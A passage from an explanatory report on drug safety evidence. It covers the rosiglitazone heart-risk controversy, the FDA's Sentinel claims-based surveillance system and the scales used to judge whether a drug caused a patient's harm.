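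Researchers can defend either including or excluding the trials with no recorded heart attacks. Excluding them discards data on thousands of patients who had no recorded harm, but including them assumes that no heart attacks occurred, when some may have gone unrecorded.

### The reanalyses

George Diamond and colleagues reanalysed the trials within three months. According to HealthDay's *Researchers Fault Recent Meta-Analysis on Rosiglitazone*, they criticised Nissen and Wolski for not testing how far their conclusions depended on methodological choices. Using other methods, they found lower odds ratios, and the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant.

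Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, thought that Diamond's methods were biased towards finding no effect, but they too found that the result depended on the analyst's decisions. They identified 12 more eligible trials with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. When they averaged risk differences over all 54 trials, the increases in heart attacks (p = 0.06) and cardiovascular deaths (p = 0.16) were not statistically significant.

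They then kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups. Some of the original trials had compared it with another diabetes drug, which might itself affect the heart. With the Peto method, both harms looked larger than in the original analysis and were statistically significant. The risk difference for heart attacks was 0.21 percentage points, or one extra heart attack for every 476 patients, but the confidence interval ran from one in 244 to one in 10,000.

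Sonal Singh and Yoon Loke, who had published their own meta-analysis, replied that Friedrich and colleagues paid too much attention to p-values, since nearly every method pointed towards harm. They had a point, because the difference between p = 0.03 and p = 0.06 is small, even though the usual threshold of 0.05 lies between them. But the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysts largely reused the same trials and any flaw in those trials would affect all the results.

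Differences in dropout rates may have made rosiglitazone look more harmful than it was. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a similar set of 54 rosiglitazone trials that researchers still use to test statistical methods. In 66% of them, the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group than in the rosiglitazone group. If researchers stopped recording events when patients dropped out, they followed the rosiglitazone patients for longer and would have counted more heart attacks among them even if the drug were harmless.

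### The RECORD trial

RECORD was supposed to provide better evidence. It enrolled 4,447 people already taking one of two standard diabetes drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone, and the other half took the two standard drugs together. The main outcome was a hospital stay or death from cardiovascular causes.

GSK released interim results from the RECORD trial within weeks of Nissen and Wolski's paper, and the final results followed in 2009. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that after an average of 5.5 years, the hazard ratio for the main outcome was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). For heart attacks it was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63). That interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had found, so the trial could not rule out either. It did show that rosiglitazone roughly doubled the risk of heart failure.

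The trial was inconclusive about heart attacks mainly because so few patients had one. Its planners had expected 11% of patients a year to have a main-outcome event, but only about 3.5% did. GSK described the low event rate as a limitation in internal documents as early as 2004.

Critics also objected that RECORD was open-label, so patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. A committee unaware of the treatment assignments judged whether each reported event met the trial's definitions, but it saw only the cases that doctors sent to it. A doctor who trusted rosiglitazone might have been slower to send a patient with chest pain to hospital, or to report the event. In 2010, Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, read case files from the trial and concluded that errors in handling them had favoured rosiglitazone.

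Such errors matter especially in a trial designed to show that one treatment is no worse than another. Missed events, vague diagnoses and patients who stop taking their assigned drug tend to make the groups look alike, which is the result the company hopes for.

### Two advisory votes and a halted trial

In July 2007 an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of ischaemia, but voted 22 to 1 that it should stay on the market. FDA scientists told the meeting that the drug had been associated with about 83,000 extra heart attacks since 1999. This figure is uncertain for the same reasons as the estimates for Vioxx. In November the agency added a boxed warning, its most prominent type, about ischaemia.

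The FDA also asked GSK for a new trial, called TIDE, comparing rosiglitazone with other treatments, including pioglitazone (Actos), a drug of the same type. In an earlier trial, patients on pioglitazone had 16% fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths than those on placebo. The Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley, Baucus Release Committee Report on Avandia* (2010) quotes two FDA safety officials who concluded in October 2008 that any trial comparing the two drugs "would be unethical and exploitative". They saw strong evidence that rosiglitazone was riskier and no evidence that it had any advantage.

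The evidence made some officials unwilling to expose patients to rosiglitazone, but it did not convince everyone that the drug caused heart attacks. A trial could have resolved the disagreement, but only by giving thousands of people the suspect drug. One such trial, TIDE, began recruiting anyway, and the FDA halted it in 2010.

A second advisory committee met in July 2010. Eighteen of its 33 members found enough evidence for serious concern about ischaemia compared with diabetes drugs of other types, six did not, and nine were undecided. They divided further over what to do:

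| Recommendation | Votes |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the drug | 12 |
| Restrict it and strengthen the warnings | 10 |
| Strengthen the warnings only | 7 |
| Change nothing | 3 |
| Abstained | 1 |

Withdrawal won the most votes of any option, but 20 members wanted to keep the drug available in some form.

The American and European regulators both announced their decisions on 23 September 2010. The FDA limited new prescriptions to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs, including pioglitazone, and later set up a controlled-distribution programme to enforce this. The EMA recommended suspending the drug because European doctors had already been told not to give it to several groups of heart patients, and the agency could find no further restriction that would reduce the risk enough.

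Publicity had already reduced use of the drug. Drug Discovery and Development reports that annual revenue from Avandia fell from $2.2 billion in 2006 to $1.2 billion by 2008, two years before either regulator restricted it.

### The re-examination of RECORD

At the FDA's request, researchers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute reassessed the events in the RECORD trial. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* notes that their review confirmed the original findings. In June 2013 most members of another advisory committee favoured easing or ending the American restrictions.

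The FDA agreed that November. In a statement quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013), it said that these data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007. It also released GSK from having to complete TIDE. The agency still acknowledged some uncertainty in its notice *Rosiglitazone-containing diabetes medicines*. In December 2015 it ended the last special requirements after finding no relevant new safety information.

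The Duke review answered the suspicion that RECORD's staff had misclassified events in the company's favour, but it could not recover events that doctors had never recorded. The estimate for heart attacks barely changed, and because the trial had too few of them, an increase of more than half remained possible. The phrase "do not confirm" was therefore accurate, but RECORD had not refuted the signal.

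### Patient-level data in 2020

Nissen and Wolski had asked GSK to release its data on individual patients for independent analysis, and GSK eventually did so through an online platform. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 33 trials with 21,156 patients, then added summary data from other trials. Its main analyses left out RECORD because of the dispute over it.

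With the patient-level data, the odds ratio for heart failure was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09). The estimates for heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths were smaller and less certain. The table compares these estimates with the earlier results.

| Analysis | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |
| The same trials plus interim RECORD data | 1.35 (1.04 to 1.75) | 1.08 (0.78 to 1.51) |
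| Wallach and colleagues, patient-level data | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) |
| Wallach and colleagues, with summary data added | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) | 1.12 (0.72 to 1.76) |

The estimates of heart attack risk fell as researchers added data, though the method may explain part of the fall. For trials with events in only one group, Wallach and colleagues added 0.5 to the counts, which can understate a harm when the groups differ in size.

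Researchers still disagreed over the counts when they had patient-level data. Wallach and colleagues found more heart attacks in the files than the earlier summaries had reported, but fewer cardiovascular deaths. After publication, Marciniak questioned their figures. Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021), in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data*, admitted that they had undercounted deaths in four trials. They think GSK's files for one of these, ADOPT, lacked some deaths, perhaps because of steps taken to protect patients' identities. The other three trials had no separate file of deaths, so they had searched the adverse event files, which recorded deaths inconsistently.

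They could not rerun the original analysis because their access to the data had expired around the time they submitted the paper, but they maintain that their overall conclusions still hold. Two GSK documents on ADOPT also gave different death counts, one 48 and the other 96, apparently because the first excluded deaths more than 30 days after a patient's last dose.

### The demand for heart trials of new diabetes drugs

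Nissen and Wolski had argued that lower blood sugar was not enough reason to approve a diabetes drug whose effect on the heart was unknown. In December 2008 the FDA told manufacturers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to rule out a large increase in cardiovascular risk before approval. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would usually have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

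These limits determine how large the trials must be. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of meeting the first limit, its trials must record about 122 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. The second limit requires about 611. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, recording 611 events takes about 30,000 patient-years, such as 10,000 people followed for three years. Rosiglitazone would have failed the stricter test in 2007, because the upper end of the confidence interval for heart attacks was 1.98.

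The trials were expensive, but they found effects nobody had been looking for. AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* recounts that a 2015 trial showed a benefit in heart failure from empagliflozin, one of a newer group of diabetes drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors. Patients on empagliflozin were also 38% less likely to die of cardiovascular causes than those on placebo. In 2016 a trial of liraglutide, from another group, found 13% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. In another trial, saxagliptin did not increase heart attacks, but it raised hospital admissions for heart failure by 27%.

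In March 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the requirement for a dedicated heart trial of every drug. It noted that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of heart attack or similar events. Its draft guidance asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure before approval, including hundreds of patients who were over 65 or had heart or kidney disease. This would cost less and correct a weakness of the older trials, which had enrolled few such people. But if 2% of patients have an event each year, 4,000 patient-years yields only about 80 events, too few to reliably detect a 43% increase in heart attacks.

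### The Senate inquiry and the guilty plea

Investigators for the Senate Finance Committee reviewed more than 250,000 pages of documents and found that GSK executives had called Buse a "renegade", complained to his superiors and threatened to sue him. The executive who phoned the university denied trying to intimidate Buse and said he had wanted to know whether a rival company was paying him.

The investigators also learned that GSK had read Nissen and Wolski's paper before it was published. A GSK consultant, who was reviewing it in confidence for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, faxed it to the company the day after its submission. A company statistician found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented". The head of research, Moncef Slaoui, wrote to colleagues that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached similar conclusions about ischaemia. When the paper came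 out, GSK said that it strongly disagreed and that trials such as RECORD were better evidence.

Even after checking the paper's calculation, GSK could honestly have doubted that rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. Its presentation of RECORD as "compelling evidence" of safety is harder to justify, because its own staff had written for years that the trial had too few events.

In July 2010 the Senate Finance Committee sent the FDA further documents, which its *Finance Committee Letter to the FDA Regarding Avandia* (2010) describes. One concerned a GSK study in which rosiglitazone did worse than pioglitazone on cholesterol and other blood fats. An executive had written in 2000 that the results "should not see the light of day to anyone outside of GSK". In 2001 the company had also analysed heart attacks in its trials. It gave the FDA the underlying data but never the analysis.

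GSK responded that the investigators had used documents selectively and ignored better evidence. It cited seven large randomised trials reported since 2007, none of which had found a statistically significant link with heart attacks, and an independent meta-analysis of 164 trials that found no link. This is a serious reply to the claim that rosiglitazone causes heart attacks, but it does not explain why the company kept unfavourable studies private.

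In July 2012, as part of a $3 billion settlement, GSK pleaded guilty to federal charges involving three of its drugs. For rosiglitazone, it admitted breaking reporting rules by leaving certain safety data out of its reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. The omissions included data from two studies begun because European regulators were concerned about the drug's effects on the heart. The plea did not establish that rosiglitazone had caused heart attacks.

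### Late action or weak evidence?

Those who think regulators acted too late can point out that GSK, the FDA and two outside researchers had all found an excess of ischaemia or heart attacks by mid-2007. Rosiglitazone certainly caused heart failure, nobody had shown that it prevented heart attacks or deaths, and doctors could prescribe pioglitazone instead. On this view, even a moderate probability of harm was a good reason to stop using the drug, and the three years between the first advisory vote and the restriction exposed patients to a risk when they could have had the same benefits from another drug.

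The case against the restrictions is that regulators acted on an estimate whose confidence interval barely excluded no effect, and which later shrank. The apparent excess of cardiovascular deaths largely disappeared once RECORD's interim results were included. The restrictions also removed an option for patients who had done well on rosiglitazone. The alternative, pioglitazone, had risks of its own, and France suspended it in 2011 over a possible link with bladder cancer.

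There is now strong evidence that rosiglitazone increases the risk of heart failure. The evidence on heart attacks is compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about a third or a half, depending on the analysis. The 2010 restrictions are therefore easier to justify as a judgement about benefits and risks than as a finding that the drug causes heart attacks. GSK could have narrowed the uncertainty by starting a larger, blinded trial in high-risk patients once it knew that RECORD had too few events. By the time the FDA asked for a new trial in 2007, many doctors already had reason to avoid the drug.

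## Searching insurance and medical records: the FDA's Sentinel system

The disputes over Vioxx and rosiglitazone dragged on partly because the trials recorded too few heart attacks to settle them. Meanwhile, millions of people were taking the drugs, and American insurers were receiving bills, called claims, for their prescriptions and hospital stays. Claims carry dates and diagnosis codes, so an analyst can find everyone who started a drug, count how many later had a heart attack, and do the same for people on another drug. Claims therefore supply the denominator and the comparison group that case reports lack.

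Regulators call this active surveillance, because they look for a harm themselves instead of waiting for someone to report it. The FDA's version is Sentinel, which it built after Congress ordered such a system in 2007. Its central part is the Active Risk Identification and Analysis system (ARIA), which consists of the insurers' data and standard programs for analysing them.

### The data stay with the insurers

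According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), each insurer in Sentinel converts its patient records to a common format and keeps them on its own computers, not in a central store. The Operations Center runs the system for the FDA and sends every insurer the same program when it has a question. The insurers run the program and return only summary results, such as the number of patients and heart attacks in each group, which the Center combines. Because the Center cannot inspect the raw records, insurers must first run software that checks more than 900 features of their data for errors.

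By April 2024 the database covered over 1.3 billion person-years and 371 million patient identifiers, more than the population of the United States. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System*, an earlier report covering the years to 2021, explains that someone who changes insurer can receive a new identifier. The average identifier covers only about three and a half years, which makes slow-developing harms such as cancer hard to study. The data also arrive late, because most insurers update them only every 3 to 12 months.

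### One query from start to finish

Slides from Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Sixteenth Annual Sentinel Initiative Public Workshop* (2024) describe a query about whether SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, cause acute pancreatitis (sudden inflammation of the pancreas). Insurance claims alone were not detailed enough to answer the question, so researchers used two smaller databases that link claims to medical records. The other steps resembled those of an ordinary Sentinel study.

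The researchers first defined the exposure as starting an SGLT2 inhibitor. Counting from the first prescription matters because people who have taken a drug for years are those who tolerated it. The researchers then defined the outcome, pancreatitis, using a program that identifies it from diagnosis codes, laboratory results and doctors' notes.

The comparison group was patients starting DPP-4 inhibitors, another class of diabetes drugs, because comparing patients starting SGLT2 inhibitors with the general population would have mixed the effects of the drug with those of diabetes.

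The two groups still differed, because doctors do not choose drugs at random. The researchers therefore estimated each patient's propensity score, the probability that someone with the same age, illnesses and other characteristics would receive an SGLT2 inhibitor. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 20%, so 20 receive an SGLT2 inhibitor and 80 receive a DPP-4 inhibitor. In one common method, the analyst counts each of the 20 as 5 people and each of the 80 as 1.25. Each group then counts as 100 people with the same characteristics.

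| | SGLT2 inhibitors | DPP-4 inhibitors | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First database: patients | 30,174 | 42,255 | |
| Cases of pancreatitis | 88 | 148 | 0.92 (0.69 to 1.22) |
| Second database: patients | 11,943 | 12,747 | |
| Cases of pancreatitis | 44 | 94 | 0.71 (0.47 to 1.07) |
| Both databases | | | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.07) |

The researchers concluded that an increase in risk was unlikely. That is a reasonable conclusion about how the two groups of drugs compare. But, as with Vioxx and the older painkillers, comparing them would not reveal a harm that both groups cause.

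Weighting can only balance characteristics that appear in the data or are closely related to something that does. Another project in the slides compared two drugs that help people stop smoking, varenicline and bupropion. Doctors' notes mentioned suicidal thoughts in 10.5% of the bupropion patients and 6.6% of the varenicline patients. Claims did not capture this difference, which could make varenicline look safer for mental health than it is. Adjusting for the claims data removed most of the imbalance, but analysts cannot count on that for every drug.

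The pancreatitis query took 150 to 180 days, not counting the time to update the data. Writing and agreeing on the study plan took 90 to 120 of those days, and the analysis took about 30. That timetable depended on already having a tested method of identifying pancreatitis.

### Testing the same question repeatedly

If analysts wait for several years of data, they may find a harm too late to protect many patients. But testing every few months raises the risk of a false alarm, as in the repeated analyses of the Vioxx trials. Sequential testing controls that risk by requiring stronger evidence at each test. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues argued in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* that both vaccines and drugs need such methods, so that researchers can detect harms as soon as possible after launch.

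Suppose analysts would expect 5 heart attacks so far among a drug's users if the drug were harmless, but they count 12. That count is about 33 times as probable if the true average is 12 as it is if the true average is 5. In the maximised sequential probability ratio test, analysts raise an alarm when this ratio crosses a limit. They set the limit so that a harmless drug has only a 5% chance of crossing it at any time during the monitoring. If they plan to continue until the expected number reaches 10, the limit is about 32, so 12 heart attacks are just enough. In a single test at the same point, 10 would have been enough. The threshold is higher here because analysts test early and repeatedly, which gives a harmless drug more chances to raise a false alarm.

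Sentinel's standard programs now include sequential testing. The FDA has tried it out on COVID-19 treatments and written a general plan for future studies.

### How soon would the records have exposed Vioxx?

*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) applied a sequential test to old data from nine American health plans. The test covered five known drug harms and two drug-event pairs with no known link. The drugs included rofecoxib, the active ingredient of Vioxx. The test detected four of the five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and raised no alarm about the other two pairs.

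If monitoring had begun when Vioxx was approved in May 1999 and taken that long, the alarm would have come between June 2000 and August 2002. That is two to four years before the withdrawal, but after the VIGOR trial found the excess of heart attacks in March 2000. The 2026 study of British records, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, similarly concluded that the risk was detectable within two years of the drug's launch in Britain.

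A database as large as Sentinel might have detected the risk sooner, because more users means more heart attacks in a given time. But it could not have shortened the time the drug took to cause harm, or the months insurers need to update their data. The researchers in both studies also knew from hindsight which drug and which harm to examine. In 2000 the biology of Vioxx gave good reason to monitor heart attacks, but for many drugs there is no such clue about which harm to look for.

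A warning from insurance claims might not have ended the argument either. Merck dismissed similar studies at the time, and it could fairly have objected that claims do not show who takes aspirin, which lowers the risk of heart attack and is sold without a prescription. Still, an independent warning in 2001 would have made it harder for Merck to attribute the whole VIGOR result to naproxen.

### Searching for harms that nobody suspects

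The FDA also uses Sentinel to look for unexpected harms, with free software called TreeScan. Diagnosis codes are arranged in a tree, where broad categories such as digestive diseases divide into narrower ones such as liver diseases, and then into single diagnoses. The software checks for an excess of cases at every level. If a drug causes a few cases of each of several liver disorders, no single diagnosis may stand out, but liver disease as a whole might.

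Testing thousands of diagnoses would normally produce many false alarms. TreeScan therefore repeats the search on many random versions of the data in which the drug has no effect, and records the largest excess in each. It raises an alert only if the excess in the real data is larger than nearly all of these.

The FDA began with three drugs in 2022, each with at least 25,000 new users. The search excluded cancers and harms related to pregnancy.

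- For semaglutide, which treats diabetes and obesity, the alerts included nausea, constipation, obesity and sleep apnoea. These were known side effects or conditions that its users often already had.
- For erenumab, which prevents migraine, they included constipation, headache, pneumonia and a category of blood-vessel disease in the brain. FDA staff looked at the histories of the patients with blood-vessel disease and thought the drug was probably not responsible.
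- For a version of filgrastim, which raises white blood cell counts, most alerts concerned muscles and bones.

The agency then made such searches routine and examined another five widely used drugs. Two of the searches so far have produced alerts that the FDA formally investigated, and it closed both investigations at the preliminary stage. No search has yet led to a confirmed new harm. Eight popular drugs are too few to judge the method by, especially since wide use and earlier trials had already revealed many of their side effects. But the results give no evidence yet that these searches find harms before doctors do.

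### What the FDA has done with the answers

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug industry representatives on 4 December, counts 784 completed analyses since 2016. It lists these contributions to the agency's work, among others:

| Use of the results | Number |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of drugs already on sale | 46 |
| Label changes | 12 |
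| Presentations to advisory committees | 8 |
| Reviews of applications for approval | 8 |
| Public safety warnings | 4 |
| Removal of special safety programmes | 2 |
| Product withdrawal | 1 |

The FDA has tested far fewer suspected harms than the total of 784 suggests. Of about 175 analyses that used the standard programs between 2022 and 2024, 106 were descriptive, counting, for example, how many people took a drug or developed a disease. Only 45 compared outcomes between groups of patients.

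Sentinel data can contribute to a label change even when the problem was discovered elsewhere. In one case, FDA staff read a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker. They used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low. The FDA added a warning to the labels of all beta-blockers based on these results, case reports and data from poison centres.

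The FDA does not name the withdrawn product in its count, but it is almost certainly Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Makena hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection and its generics*, analysts searched records of 3.4 million pregnancies and found that 6.5 per 1,000 involved the drug or a generic version. An advisory committee used the figures to judge how many women a withdrawal would affect.

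The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena in April 2023. The agency's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* explains that a larger trial after approval had failed to show any benefit, so no level of risk was justified. That reason did not come from Sentinel. If Makena is the product in the count, Sentinel has not yet contributed to a withdrawal over a newly discovered harm.

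### Questions that claims cannot answer

Before the FDA can order a company to study a serious risk, it must decide whether it could use ARIA to study the risk instead. Maro, Nguyen and colleagues review these decisions in *Six Years of the US Food and Drug Administration's Postmarket Active Risk* (2023). From 2016 to 2021, the agency used ARIA for 133 safety concerns and judged it insufficient for another 197, or 60% of the total. ARIA was most often insufficient for studying harm to the pregnancy or fetus, followed by cancer and death. It was best suited to studying blood clots, which can be identified reliably from insurance claims.

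The Operations Center records 134 more findings of insufficiency from 2022 to 2024, all but nine of them about drugs not yet approved. That is about 45 a year, compared with 33 a year before, though the FDA may simply have considered more concerns. Leaving aside those about unexpected harms in pregnancy, the most frequent reasons were:

| Reason | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Missing clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
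| Diagnosis codes that cannot identify the condition well enough | 43 |
| No tested method of finding the condition in claims | 25 |
| Information found only in text such as doctors' notes | 25 |
| Patients not followed for long enough | 25 |
| No link to another source, such as causes of death | 21 |

Several problems can prevent Sentinel from studying a single safety concern, so fixing one does not always make a study possible. The FDA also sets a high standard for identifying some illnesses. Eight concerns involved progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection. About 90% of the cases identified by an existing, tested method were real, but the agency wanted a more precise method for patients with multiple sclerosis.

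Medical records contain much of the missing information, so Sentinel's researchers have built a database that links them to claims for about 25 million people, far fewer than the claims data alone cover. In an example from the workshop slides, a population of 20 million would include about 1.5 million people with type 2 diabetes. Of these, 26,000 would take a recently approved diabetes drug, and 10,400 of those would meet the usual requirements for a study. If 2 in 1,000 patients a year develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, six months of follow-up would find about 10 cases. For an equally popular drug for rheumatoid arthritis, a rarer disease, the same calculation gives one case.

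### Sentinel 3.0 and access to the results

In December 2025 the FDA was planning a new version, Sentinel 3.0, and negotiating with the industry over the user fees that help pay for it. The agency wanted to hire ten staff to run analyses in place of contractors. At a second meeting, six days after the first, the FDA said that the lessons from the linked medical records would carry over even if it did not keep the same technical design. According to *Integrating Human and Artificial Intelligence for Robust Postmarketing Safety Surveillance Systems*, the agency has also prioritized adding more medical records and generative AI to Sentinel.

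Bringing the work in-house might reduce the months that staff and contractors spend agreeing on a study plan. It will not supply missing laboratory results or make it possible to follow patients who change insurer. Companies told the FDA that they expected ARIA to be sufficient more often as it matured, which would spare them some required studies. They also asked the agency to be more open about how it decides whether ARIA is sufficient, and to give them more access to the data.

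The FDA publishes the results of ARIA analyses, and the code for those that compare risks. Following a concern from start to finish is harder, because the information is spread over periodic reports, approval documents and web pages about individual drugs. The FDA also withholds some of it. Its list of signals under evaluation includes one from 2023 about combined hormonal contraceptives, with the suspected harm redacted. Secrecy may be justified at an early stage, since publicity can frighten patients and distort later reports. But outsiders cannot judge how quickly the FDA responds to a signal if they don't know what the suspected harm is.

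### Do few withdrawals mean failure?

Withdrawals are a poor measure of Sentinel's value because many suspicions about drugs turn out to be wrong. In 2019 a register of pregnancies suggested that modafinil and armodafinil, which keep people with sleep disorders awake, might cause heart defects in babies. The numbers were small, and the register had no good comparison group. Two Sentinel analyses found no link with heart defects, and a later one found none with other malformations. Between 2022 and 2024, 17 studies ended with the FDA deciding, partly on Sentinel's evidence, that it did not need to act.

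Sentinel has also helped the FDA to lift restrictions. Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other treatments have not helped, but it can destroy white blood cells. Patients taking it had to have regular blood tests, and a safety programme required documentation of the results. The FDA used Sentinel to study how often patients had the tests and how often their white cell counts fell. In November 2024 its advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary for safe use, and the programme ended in June 2025.

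Reassuring results are valuable only if the studies could have detected a harm. *Active surveillance for the safety and effectiveness of health products for COVID-19*, a review of 13 monitoring systems including Sentinel, found no formal assessment of the systems' reliability and validity. The review also found that Sentinel checks its data carefully, but a study with clean data can still miss a harm.

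There is also little evidence that the FDA now acts sooner. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After* (2026) found no association between the safety powers Congress granted in 2007 and the time to a drug's first safety action. But among drugs with an action within five years of approval, the median time was shorter under the new law. The study looked at the law as a whole, so it cannot isolate Sentinel's effect.

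Sentinel has so far been more useful for checking suspicions that arose elsewhere than for raising them. Researchers could find out whether it can do both by repeating the 2007 test with many more drugs, including harmless ones, and without telling the analysts which harms to look for.

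## Standards of causality and the burden of proof

A doctor or a court may need to know whether a drug harmed a particular patient (individual causation), while a regulator mainly needs to know whether the drug raises the risk of that harm among everyone who takes it (general causation). Answering one of these questions does not answer the other.

Evidence that a drug raises the risk of an illness may not show whether it caused a particular patient's illness. In the APPROVe trial, Vioxx multiplied the risk of a clotting event by 1.92. Suppose 100 people in some group would have had an event without the drug and 192 have one with it. Vioxx then accounts for 92 of the 192 events, or 48%, but no one can tell from a patient's file whether he is one of the 92. In general the share is (*RR* − 1)/*RR*, where *RR* is the relative risk, so a drug probably caused a given user's illness only if it more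 than doubles the risk. (The share can be higher if the drug also brings forward events that would have happened later anyway.) But if a patient goes into allergic shock a minute after an injection, there is little doubt about the cause, even if nobody knows how often the drug does this.

### Judging a single case

WHO-UMC, the centre in Uppsala that runs the WHO's database of reports, asks assessors to put each case into one of six categories:

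| Category | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other explanation; a convincing response when the patient stops the drug; a specific, objective disorder or recognised drug effect; the harm returns on restarting the drug, if that test is needed |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; a reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another illness or drug could also explain the event |
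| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | Assessors are waiting for more data |
| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, replaces this overall judgement with ten questions and a score. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

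Alanazi and Alanazi (2026), in *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, applied both methods to a 54-year-old man with no psychiatric history. His doctors measured his mood with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse depression. He scored 5 after four weeks on 3 mg of semaglutide a day. Two weeks after they raised the dose to 7 mg, he scored 18 and had passive thoughts of death. They gave him two antidepressants, and he recovered while still taking semaglutide. In week 16 he stopped semaglutide and stayed well. Two weeks later, with his consent, the doctors restarted it at 3 mg and checked him weekly. His score rose to 12 on that dose and to 17 after they raised it again. He then stopped for good, and four weeks later his score was 4.

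| Naranjo question | Yes | No | This case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have earlier conclusive reports described this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve after the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
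| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Had the patient reacted this way before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

An unknown answer scores 0. Alanazi and Alanazi therefore called the link "probable", and reached the same category with the WHO-UMC system.

Other assessors could defend quite different totals. Alanazi and Alanazi gave 0 for alternative causes, although they had looked for some and found none convincing. Answering "no" to that question would have added two points and made the case "definite". A sceptic could answer "yes", because depression is common and can recur on its own. The sceptic could also withhold the point for dose, because the man's mood worsened the second time before the dose went up, and the point for objective evidence, because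 the main measures were symptom ratings. The total would then be 4, or "possible". Under the WHO-UMC system, "certain" would be hard to justify whatever happened when the drug was restarted, because depression is not a specific sign of a drug effect.

The restart was also a weaker test than it looks. Semaglutide has a half-life of about a week, so roughly a quarter of the earlier level remained in the man's body when he began taking it again.

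### How well assessors agree

Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, had four specialists in Cape Town judge 48 hospital cases. Two assessed each case with the WHO-UMC system and the other two with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart based on Naranjo's questions. The two assessors using the WHO-UMC system chose the same category in 34 cases, while the two using the Liverpool tool did so in only 22. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.61 for the WHO-UMC system and 0.27 for the Liverpool tool. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, an earlier paper by the tool's developers, reports a higher kappa, but still only 0.43, for seven assessors and 37 published cases.

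In Naranjo's own study, fixed questions produced more agreement than general judgement. But answering the questions still requires judgement, and the Cape Town assessors disagreed most about how likely another cause was.

FDA reviewers have similar trouble. In Ball, Talal and colleagues' *Trust but Verify*, which describes the agency's attempts to automate this work, three experts sorted reports by how likely it was that the drug caused the reported harm. Even after the researchers merged the categories into two ("possible" or stronger, and everything else), all three experts agreed on just 61% of the reports.

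The information needed to judge causality is also often missing. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the scale's ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time. Doctors rarely give a placebo to see whether a reaction returns, and seldom have good reason to repeat a harmful treatment.

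Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, report that two experts agreed on every question in all 150 reports. This result is so different from those of the other studies that it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The best language model matched the experts' final category in 64% of cases, but it was a small model from 2024, so this figure is a poor guide to what current models can do.

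WHO-UMC warns that its categories cannot prove a link between a drug and an event or accurately measure how likely one is. They are useful for sorting reports. For example, an assessor with 200 reports of liver failure can start with the 15 that have plausible timing and no other explanation.

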